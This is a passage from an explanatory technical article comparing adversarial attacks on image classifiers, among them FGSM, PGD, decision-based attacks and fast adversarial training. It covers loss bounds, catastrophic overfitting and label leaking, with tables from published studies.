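# Why single-step, early-stopping and decision-based adversarial attacks reach lower loss than PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks

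## What an attack tries to maximise, and what "stronger" means

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In image recognition, the usual setting, a model might label a photograph of a cat correctly, then label it a dog after pixel changes too small for a person to notice. An adversarial attack is the procedure that finds such a change. Researchers use attacks mostly to measure how a model behaves in the worst case, not just on average.

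The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, usually raises it further than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one. PGD also tends to raise it further than attacks that stop once the label flips, such as the usual form of Square Attack, and attacks that use only the label, such as Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. The Carlini-Wagner attack is harder to place because one of its settings fixes how far past the point of error it aims. The literature uses "strong" in several senses, and an attack can be stronger than another in one sense but weaker in a different one, so a higher loss does not by itself make an attack stronger overall.

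### The maximisation problem

A classifier with K classes takes an input x and computes K scores, z₁ to z_K, called logits. It predicts the class with the largest logit. To turn the logits into probabilities, it exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so class k gets probability p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input x whose true class is y. A perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ in some stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain, no single pixel may change by more than ε. A common choice is ε = 8/255 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 norm caps the Euclidean length of the whole change instead, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels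 a little. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where x + δ must still be a valid image.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) put this maximisation problem at the centre of the field and treated FGSM and PGD as two attempts at solving it. The problem usually can't be solved exactly for a large network. The loss an attack reaches is therefore a lower bound on the true maximum for that model and input, and two attacks with the same budget differ in how close they get to that maximum.

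Adversarial training performs the same maximisation during training. The developer generates adversarial examples against the current model and adjusts its weights to lower the loss on them. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, in which the attacker maximises the loss over δ and the developer minimises that maximum over the weights.

### What the attacker can see

How well an attacker can search depends on what information they can get from the model. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorted attacks by the information they use, and later work has largely kept this scheme.

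A white-box attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, so the attacker knows a promising direction before taking a step. FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all need this access.

In a score-based attack, the attacker submits inputs and sees the model's scores but not its gradients. The attacker can compute the loss at any input they try, and so compare candidates, but has to find good directions by trial and error. Whether the scores are logits or probabilities makes little difference, because ln(p_k / p_y) equals z_k − z_y, apart from rounding.

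A decision-based attack uses only the model's predicted label, so the attacker cannot compute the loss. Each query reveals only whether the model misclassifies the input, so the attacker cannot distinguish a candidate on which the model is barely wrong from one on which it is confidently wrong. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) calls this the most practical threat model because deployed applications typically return only a label. Score-based and decision-based attacks are both black-box, as are the transfer-based attacks that *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviews, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the real target.

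Attackers with more access to a model sometimes do worse, even though a white-box attacker is free to ignore the gradients. This happens because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that adversarial training against a single-step attack can cause gradient masking, so that the attack reaches a loss far below the true maximum.

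### A fixed budget or the smallest change

Maximising the loss, as in the problem above, is one of two common goals. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker may instead search for δ by minimising its size.

A fixed-budget attack searches perturbations no larger than ε for the highest loss, or for any misclassification. The objective doesn't favour smaller perturbations, so the result usually lies at the edge of the budget. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls FGSM and PGD "minimum-confidence" attacks because they use all of ε to lower the model's confidence in the true class.

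A minimum-norm attack solves a different problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ for which the model misclassifies x + δ.

This objective does not reward a confident error. Once the label has flipped, the only way to improve is to move back towards the original image, so the ideal solution lies at the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, presents the two families as two ways of balancing the same trade-off, since greater confidence in the wrong class generally requires a larger perturbation.

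An attack's access to the model and its objective are separate choices, but they tend to go together. Most decision-based attacks are minimum-norm attacks, as *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* also observes. When such an attack ends at a low loss, the objective alone could explain it, so the lack of gradients isn't necessarily the cause.

### Cross-entropy and the margin

The loss in question is nearly always cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, write it in a form that depends only on differences between logits:

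cross-entropy = −ln p_y = ln(1 + Σ e^(z_k − z_y)), where the sum runs over every wrong class k.

The margin m is simpler. It is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit:

m = max z_k − z_y, with the maximum over every wrong class k.

The model misclassifies the input when m is positive and classifies it correctly when m is negative. The decision boundary is at m = 0. (Some authors define the margin with the opposite sign.) *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) calls m the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner.

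The two quantities constrain each other tightly. The sum in the cross-entropy formula has K − 1 terms, all of them positive. The term for the leading wrong class equals e^m, and no other term exceeds it. The sum therefore lies between e^m and (K − 1)e^m, which gives

ln(1 + e^m) ≤ cross-entropy ≤ ln(1 + (K − 1)e^m).

Cross-entropy approaches the lower bound when one wrong class has a much larger logit than the other wrong classes, and it equals the upper bound when all wrong classes have the same logit. The gap between the bounds is zero for two classes and otherwise less than ln(K − 1), which is about 2.2 for ten classes.

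| Margin m | Model's answer | Lower bound on cross-entropy, any K | Upper bound for K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | correct | 0.007 | 0.059 |
| 0 | on the boundary | 0.693 | 2.303 |
| 5 | wrong | 5.007 | 7.198 |
| 10 | wrong | 10.000 | 12.197 |

The lower bound on the loss rises by less than 0.7 as the margin goes from −5 to 0, and by 4.3 as it goes from 0 to 5. Beyond the boundary, each unit of margin adds about one unit of loss. So most of a very high cross-entropy loss accumulates after the model is already wrong. For a ten-class model, an attack that ends exactly on the boundary has a loss between 0.69 and 2.30, regardless of how good its search was.

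The table also shows that cross-entropy and misclassification are different measures. Le and colleagues point out that with K classes, a correctly classified input can have a loss of almost ln K, while a misclassified one can have a loss as low as ln 2. For ten classes, an input with a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 may be classified correctly or incorrectly.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in this region. A ten-class version might compare two perturbations. The first gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight classes 0.10 each, so the model is still correct, with a loss of 2.21. The second gives the true class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51, so the model is wrong, but its loss is only 0.71. An attacker who picks the perturbation with the higher cross-entropy would choose the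 first, which doesn't cause a misclassification.

Robey and colleagues trace the problem to attacks reusing a loss designed for training. Classification error jumps between 0 and 1, so gradient methods cannot work on it directly, and developers minimise cross-entropy instead. This is sound for training because cross-entropy (divided by ln 2) is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it limits how large the error can be. An attacker wants to raise the error, and raising an upper bound does not guarantee that. Maximising the margin m avoids this problem. If the largest m within the budget is positive, the attacker has an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists.

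The ambiguous region is narrow compared with the range of losses possible on a vulnerable model. At m = 10, the loss is at least 10, far above the loss for any correct answer from a ten-class model. For an input near the boundary, however, the ambiguous region can determine whether the attack succeeds.

### Three measures of strength

Mądry and colleagues describe strong adversarial examples as ones that fool a model with high confidence using only a small perturbation. This description combines three properties that researchers measure separately.

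The loss an attack reaches is the average cross-entropy, or another stated loss, over the set of inputs it attacks. The ideal version is the expected worst-case loss within the budget, which Carlini and colleagues give as one common definition of a model's robustness.

The share of inputs fooled is the proportion that the model misclassifies under attack at a given ε. Papers often report robust accuracy instead, which is the share the model still classifies correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Both measures depend only on whether m is positive, not on how large it is.

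Researchers measure minimum-norm attacks by the size of the change they make to the input, typically as a mean or median distance over the test set. Brendel and colleagues, for instance, scored attacks by the median squared ℓ2 distance, which does not improve when an attack makes the model more confident in its mistake.

If a minimum-norm attack records the smallest successful perturbation for each input, then the share fooled at any ε is the proportion of inputs whose recorded distance is at most ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call the plot of robust accuracy against ε the robustness-perturbation curve. A median distance and a success rate at a single ε each give one point on that curve, generally not the same one, and Cinà and colleagues warn that the two figures cannot be compared directly. The choice of point also affects how models rank. When Scionis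 and colleagues moved ε away from the benchmark's reference value under the ℓ2 norm, 17 defended models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

The loss an attack reaches is not linked to the other measures in this way. Suppose two attacks run on the same five images with the same ε, and the model classifies all five correctly beforehand. Suppose also that a single wrong class dominates each time, so the loss is very close to ln(1 + e^m). The figures below are invented.

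| Image | Attack A: margin | Attack A: loss | Attack B: margin | Attack B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.31 | 8 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.31 | 8 | 8.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.31 | 6 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.31 | −1 | 0.31 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.13 | −1 | 0.31 |
| **Result** | **4 of 5 fooled** | **mean 1.08** | **3 of 5 fooled** | **mean 4.53** |

Attack A fools the model on more images, leaving it with a robust accuracy of 20% against 40% for attack B, yet attack B reaches a mean loss more than four times as high. Attack B also has the higher median loss, at 6.00 against 1.31. This could easily happen in practice. An attacker who stops on each image as soon as the model errs can use the saved computation on harder cases such as image 4, while an attacker who keeps going on images 1 to 3 raises the loss there without fooling the model on any new image.

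Higher loss and lower robust accuracy often go together. When Croce and Hein compared PGD with an improved version of it on adversarially trained models, the version that reached the higher loss almost always gave the lower robust accuracy too. But both attacks maximised the same loss within the same budget, and the two measures may not agree when the objective or the stopping rule changes.

Le and colleagues prove that worst-case cross-entropy can rank models incorrectly by robustness. A model that no perturbation within the budget can fool may have a higher worst-case cross-entropy than one that such perturbations can fool on nearly every input.

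### Why an attack ends at a low loss

An attack may follow a poor direction, either because it uses only the gradient at the starting point, as FGSM does, or because it has no access to gradients and must estimate a direction. It may stop at the first misclassification, when m has only just become positive, as early-stopped PGD and the usual form of Square Attack do. Or it may have a different objective. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump prioritise a smaller change to the input over a higher loss, so they return to the decision boundary by design.

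These problems are easy to confuse, partly because a single attack can have more than one of them. Better gradient estimates will raise the final loss only if the attack is moving in a poor direction. They do little for an attack that stops just past the boundary or is designed to return to it.

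## One gradient step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss once, at the original image, and then changes every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that should raise the loss. That direction is correct at the original image but may be wrong by the end of the step.

### From the tangent plane to the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM by replacing the loss with its tangent plane at x. Let d be the number of pixel values in the image, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to them. For a small perturbation δ,

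L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

An ℓ∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value between −ε and ε, whatever values the others take, so the allowed perturbations form a box. The attacker can then maximise the sum one term at a time. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which gives

δ = ε · sign(g).

The predicted gain in loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|), or ε‖g‖₁. In practice, the attacker also clips any pixel value outside the valid range.

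The gain is a sum over all the pixels, so many tiny changes can add up. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the perturbation shifts the output by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the average size of a gradient component were 0.01, a budget of 8/255 would give a predicted gain of 0.96, even though no pixel value changes by more than about 3% of its range.

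For logistic regression, the simplest two-class model, FGSM is exact. Although the loss is curved, it always rises as a linear score falls, so the perturbation that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. FGSM also fooled one of their neural networks on 89.4% of handwritten digits, and they concluded that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the tangent plane to be a good guide.

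*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they compute a different linear function in each of many small regions. An image and its FGSM example lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more regions than a line in a random direction did. This rules out strict linearity, but neighbouring regions can have almost the same slope, so we can't tell from the number of crossings how much loss FGSM misses by assuming linearity.

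### How far the prediction can be wrong

The size of the error depends on how quickly the gradient changes. Suppose the gradient is β-Lipschitz, which means that moving a Euclidean distance r changes it by at most βr. The true loss then differs from the tangent plane by at most β/2 times the squared Euclidean length of the perturbation. FGSM changes all d values by ε (leaving aside clipping and zero gradients), so its squared length is ε²d, and

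L(x + δ) − L(x) ≥ ε‖g‖₁ − βε²d/2.

By the same argument, no perturbation in the box can raise the loss by more than ε‖g‖₁ + βε²d/2. FGSM therefore falls short of the maximum by at most βε²d.

Doubling ε doubles the predicted gain but quadruples the possible error. The possible error also grows in proportion to the curvature and to the dimension d, while ‖g‖₁ grows at most with the square root of d for a gradient of fixed Euclidean length. Once ε exceeds 2‖g‖₁/(βd), the lower bound is negative and guarantees no gain, though the attack may still work.

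If the gradient is constant throughout the box, β is zero and FGSM finds the exact maximum. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) started from this case to study when FGSM fails. The bound does not strictly apply to piecewise linear networks, whose gradients jump at the edges of regions, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the linear approximation is also better for shorter perturbations in these networks.

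A made-up loss with two inputs shows how badly one step can go wrong:

L(a, b) = 2 + a + b − 3ab, with |a| ≤ 1 and |b| ≤ 1.

At the origin the loss is 2 and the gradient is (1, 1), so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The tangent plane gives a loss of 4 there, but the actual loss is 1, lower than at the start. The maximum is 5, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Because of the last term, the slope in a is 1 − 3b, so raising a increases the loss only while b is below 1/3, and the same holds with a and b swapped. Raising either input alone would have increased the loss, but FGSM raises both at once.

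For this loss β is 3, so the lower bound on the gain is 2 − 3 = −1, and the actual gain equals this bound. The result is less extreme for smaller budgets.

| Budget ε | Loss predicted by the tangent plane | Loss FGSM reaches | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| 1/3 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 1/2 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 2/3 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

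Up to ε = 1/3, FGSM finds the true maximum even though the predicted loss is too high, because it needs only the right sign for each input, not an accurate prediction. Above 1/3, the signs are wrong, and a larger budget makes the result worse. Shortening the step does not solve the problem, because the highest loss anywhere along FGSM's direction is 2.33.

### One step and many steps on real networks

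Ordinary models seldom behave as badly as the toy loss, but one step falls further behind many steps as the budget grows. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured this in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a variant of FGSM that takes one signed gradient step towards the class the network gives the lowest probability. The iterated version has the same target but takes many steps of one brightness level each. They ran both attacks on a network with standard training and on one trained against the one-step attack. The figures are the share of images that each network still classified correctly, with ε in brightness levels out of 255.

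| Training | Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Standard | Many steps | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Against one step | One step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Against one step | Many steps | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

On the standard network, the two attacks are fairly close at ε = 2. At ε = 16, the iterated attack fools the network on nearly every image, while the one-step attack does slightly worse than at ε = 8, as expected if the step overshoots. Training against the one-step attack raised accuracy under that attack to within a few points of the 77.6% that the network reached on clean images, but gave almost no protection against the iterated attack.

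These are accuracies, and the loss could behave differently. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples and plotted its average cross-entropy loss against ε under FGSM and PGD at two points in training. The two attacks reached similar losses at ε = 8/255 after 4,000 weight updates, but PGD reached a far higher loss than FGSM after 60,000. When they trained the same kind of network on PGD examples, the curves stayed close at both points.

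The FGSM loss rose steadily with ε on the PGD-trained network but not on the FGSM-trained one, where a larger step could end at a lower loss, as it does on the toy loss above ε = 1/3. The gap between FGSM and PGD therefore depends partly on the model, and training can widen it.

One step is nearly enough when ε is small or the gradient hardly changes within the box. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM training runs at ε = 8/255, the average PGD loss was at most 1.05 times the average FGSM loss until training failed. Before that point, taking 50 or more steps would gain an attacker very little extra loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no failure with plain FGSM training on ImageNet, where researchers often use an ε of 2/255 or 4/255.

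### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found that networks they had trained on FGSM examples were much more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images. The attack should have raised the loss, but it was turning wrong answers into right ones.

Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. A label leaks when the network correctly classifies an adversarial example built with the true label but misclassifies one built from the same image without it. FGSM uses the true label to compute the loss, and it changes the image in a simple, predictable way. The sign pattern can therefore carry information about the label, and a network trained on many such patterns can learn to use it. In support of this explanation, they found that the effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label or took many steps, which makes the pattern harder to predict.

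They then went back to an adversarially trained digit classifier from the 2014 work and found leaking there too, on 79 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than it removed. They advised against measuring robustness with FGSM in its usual form, and suggested replacing the true label with the network's own prediction.

That may not be a complete remedy, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reported label leaking even when the attack did not use true labels. It attributed the leaking more to the shape of the loss. Over a range of small ε, a step along the sign of the gradient lowered the loss of networks trained on one-step adversarial examples, which would raise accuracy whether or not the perturbation carried a label. The two explanations are compatible, since a network that responds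 to the pattern by giving the right answer will also have a low loss on the perturbed input.

### Catastrophic overfitting

During FGSM training, a network can also suddenly lose almost all its robustness to PGD while remaining robust to FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*.

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points that the attack finds. It can do this by lowering the loss throughout the box, which makes the model robust, or by shaping the loss so that FGSM's single step lands at a low point while the loss stays high elsewhere. The training loss is the same in both cases because it is computed only at the points that FGSM reaches.

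The toy loss can show how one turns into the other. If we replace the 3 with a number c that training can adjust, the loss becomes 2 + a + b − c·ab. The gradient at the origin is (1, 1) for any c, so FGSM always moves to (1, 1), where the loss is 4 − c. The loss at (1, −1) is 2 + c. As c rises from 0 to 1, FGSM still finds the true maximum, which falls from 4 to 3, so the model becomes more robust. Beyond c = 1, the true maximum is 2 + c, which rises as fast as the FGSM loss falls, so a developer who saw only the FGSM loss would think the model was still improving.

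Real networks fail in a similar way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a ResNet-18 through FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. Alignment is 1 if the gradient direction is constant and near 0 if the two directions are unrelated. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass.

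The failure occurs even in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters. In that network, one filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero brought gradient alignment back up from 0.08 to 0.71. The analysis did not identify individual filters as the cause in deep networks.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the event at finer intervals by saving a ResNet-18 every 100 batches (a batch is the group of images used for one weight update). Within one interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. If both attacks changed every pixel value by the full ε, a cosine of 0.82 would mean that the signs of their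 changes matched for 91% of the values, and a cosine of 0 would mean that they matched for half, as expected by chance.

Pan also tested why training does not repair the damage. He kept a running average of the network's weights, which stayed robust through the collapse, and then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness to PGD. Training follows the slope of the training loss, which is almost flat along this line, so it does not move the weights back.

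Other work has examined what the collapsed network responds to. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) gave each image a random label and built the FGSM example for that label, to separate the information in the perturbation from the information in the image. It concluded that after the collapse the perturbation contains the label it was built with, and that this label information eventually dominates the network's prediction. Catastrophic overfitting would then be an extreme form of label leaking. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that an attacker plants in training data to force a particular answer. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network also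 stops using nearly all the features that several classes share. That could be because a network that can get the label from the perturbation has less use for them.

### Random starts

Wong and colleagues found a way to prevent the collapse at moderate budgets with little computation. Random-start FGSM moves to a random point in the box and computes the gradient there instead of at the original image. It then takes a signed step of size α and clips the result back into the box. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested them against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

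| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, seven steps | – | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Adding a random start to FGSM training raised accuracy under PGD attack from zero to within about five points of PGD training, and training took less than a fifth as long. But accuracy collapsed again with a step of 16/255, which always reaches the edge of the box of allowed perturbations.

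Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts work by making the training examples more varied, since plain FGSM produces only corners of the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to produce only corners too. Training on these examples gave 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety inside the box is not essential.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. Part of the signed step cancels out the random move, and clipping removes more. They calculated that the average squared change per pixel value is at most

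ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε), or about 0.79ε² for α = 1.25ε,

compared with ε² for plain FGSM. By the error bound above, a perturbation with a squared length about a fifth smaller has a correspondingly smaller possible error. If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a shorter step should work equally well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried a step of 7/255 with no randomness and got a robust accuracy of 45.35%, against 45.60% with a random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM at 8/255. In all three cases they stopped training early to avoid the worst of the collapse.

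A shorter perturbation is a weaker attack. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) had already found that a random start prevents label leaking during training but makes a one-step attack less effective for testing a finished model. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's training experiments on CIFAR-10, a random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

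### Gradient alignment and N-FGSM

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty, equal to one minus the gradient alignment, to the training loss. This steers training toward networks whose gradient direction stays the same across the box, so the single step remains accurate. FGSM training with GradAlign did not collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255. However, it takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training, because the penalty contains a gradient that must itself be differentiated to update the weights.

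De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, got a similar result without the penalty. Their method, N-FGSM, adds random noise of up to 2ε to each pixel value, takes an ordinary FGSM step of size ε from the noisy image, and does not clip the result back into the box. Training examples can therefore lie well outside the budget, but test attacks still stay within it. N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness in a third of the training time.

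On ImageNet, de Jorge and colleagues compared it with other methods that take about the same time. They measured accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, using the same ε in training and testing.

| Training attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| Random-start FGSM | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |

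Plain FGSM is as good as any other method in the table at 2/255, but it collapses at 6/255, while the two methods with noise do not.

N-FGSM is a problem for the explanation based on length, because its perturbations are longer than plain FGSM's. Its signed step is also no shorter, so the error bound gives no reason to expect it to be more accurate. The noise seems to matter, since larger steps needed more of it. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave a robust accuracy of 49.68% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, but a step of 1.5ε led to a collapse. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss during training, much as GradAlign does, and their plots of the loss surface show no distortion after N-FGSM training. The two findings may not conflict, because shortening the step reduces ε in the error term and smoothing the loss reduces β, and both make a single step more accurate.

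Neither remedy fully replaces PGD in training. De Jorge and colleagues found that ten-step PGD training gave higher robust accuracy than any one-step method they tried, and that the gap grew with ε. However, it took about ten times as much computation as plain FGSM by their count.

### Recent one-step training methods

More recent methods use the same idea of keeping the loss close to linear, but try to do so at little extra cost.

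Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) focus on the fixed step size in *SORA*. They took a collapsed network trained at ε = 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM at other values. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, so the smaller step did more damage. They call this epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues saw a version of it in 2016, when networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value, and recommended drawing ε at random for each example.

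SORA instead adapts the step size to the curvature of the loss. It divides the slope along FGSM's direction at the end of the step by the slope at the start to get a ratio v. This ratio is 1 if the loss is linear and negative if the loss is already falling by the end of the step. If the slope changes at a constant rate, the loss along that direction peaks at a step of α/(1 − v), where α is the step just taken. On the toy loss with a step of 1, the slope goes from 2 to −4, so v is −2 and the formula gives 1/3, which is the best step along the diagonal. SORA averages v over many batches and draws random step sizes up to the resulting limit. Measuring v adds little computation, because updating the weights already involves most of the work of computing the gradient at the perturbed image.

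A related measure, the cosine between those two gradients, also falls before collapse. In one of Teymourian and colleagues' runs, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Pan used the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions and found a longer warning period of 200 to 300 batches. Both periods are far too short to show up in a log that records results once per pass through the data.

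You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and change the loss that training minimises. Let z be the logits for the clean image and z′ the logits for the adversarial example. Cross-entropy is a smooth function of the logits, and its curvature with respect to them is never more than 1/2, so

L(z′) ≤ L(z) + ∇L(z)·(z′ − z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖².

This argument is similar to the FGSM error bound but applies to the logits, whose curvature has a known limit for every network. Training minimises the right-hand side. The last term penalises any change in the logits, even one that lowers the loss, so it discourages the kind of dip that produces label leaking. You and Lee tested the bound on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard test of four attacks.

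| Training attack | Usual loss | Quadratic bound |
|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 43.34% | 38.48% |
| N-FGSM | 45.17% | 47.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 45.75% | 47.33% |
| PGD, ten steps | 48.33% | 49.91% |

The bound improved three of these four methods by about 1.6 to 1.8 points and flattened the loss surface, but it harmed random-start FGSM. You and Lee attribute this to the poor quality of that method's examples, since smoothing the loss around uninformative points helps little. An early collapse may also have contributed. They kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, and for random-start FGSM with the bound, that version had a clean accuracy of only 71.13%. Wong and colleagues got almost the same clean accuracy when they ended collapsing runs early.

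Pan's remedy follows from his finding about averaged weights. When robust accuracy on held-out images drops, his method resets the network to the running average and continues training. Resetting is not enough for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too, so he combines it with penalties on the difference between clean and adversarial logits. On CIFAR-10, the reset reduced the share of runs that collapsed from half to none, and the runs with it averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

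Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained networks with more than 20 methods under identical conditions. PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and took about 7,000 seconds. Several one-step methods came within a percentage point of that in 2,600 to 2,900 seconds, and N-FGSM reached 47.77% in about 1,900. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet data, one of the one-step methods was slightly ahead, at 19.88% against 19.77%. Plain FGSM training scored 37.28% on CIFAR-10, but Pan and Yao selected the best version of each network from the whole of training, so this figure does not show whether accuracy later fell to zero, as it often does with this method.

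Training with one gradient step can therefore work nearly as well as training with many, as long as something keeps the loss close to linear. One step is much less reliable for testing the trained network, because a collapsed network looks most robust to the attack it trained on. A few extra steps may not reveal the collapse either. When Pan tested a collapsing network with three PGD steps of 2/255 each, its measured accuracy rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD showed its robustness disappearing.

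## Many projected steps: PGD

PGD replaces FGSM's single jump with many short steps and computes a new gradient before each one. Each step takes about as much computation as a whole FGSM attack, but its direction has to be right only for the length of that step, not all the way to the edge of the box of allowed perturbations.

PGD stands for projected gradient descent, a name from optimisation, where the usual aim is to minimise a function. An attacker uses the same method to increase the loss.

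### One iteration

Let δ_t be the perturbation after t steps. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker does the following in each iteration:

1. Compute the gradient g_t of the loss at the current point, x + δ_t.
2. Take the sign of each entry of g_t.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Bring back any value that has left the box.

In symbols,

δ_{t+1} = clip(δ_t + α · sign(g_t)),

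where clip lowers any entry above ε to ε and raises any entry below −ε to −ε. The attacker also keeps the pixel values in their valid range.

The last operation, projection, replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. A pixel value that has reached its upper limit stays there as long as its gradient is positive, but it can move away if the gradient later becomes negative. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker usually divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and projects by shrinking any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

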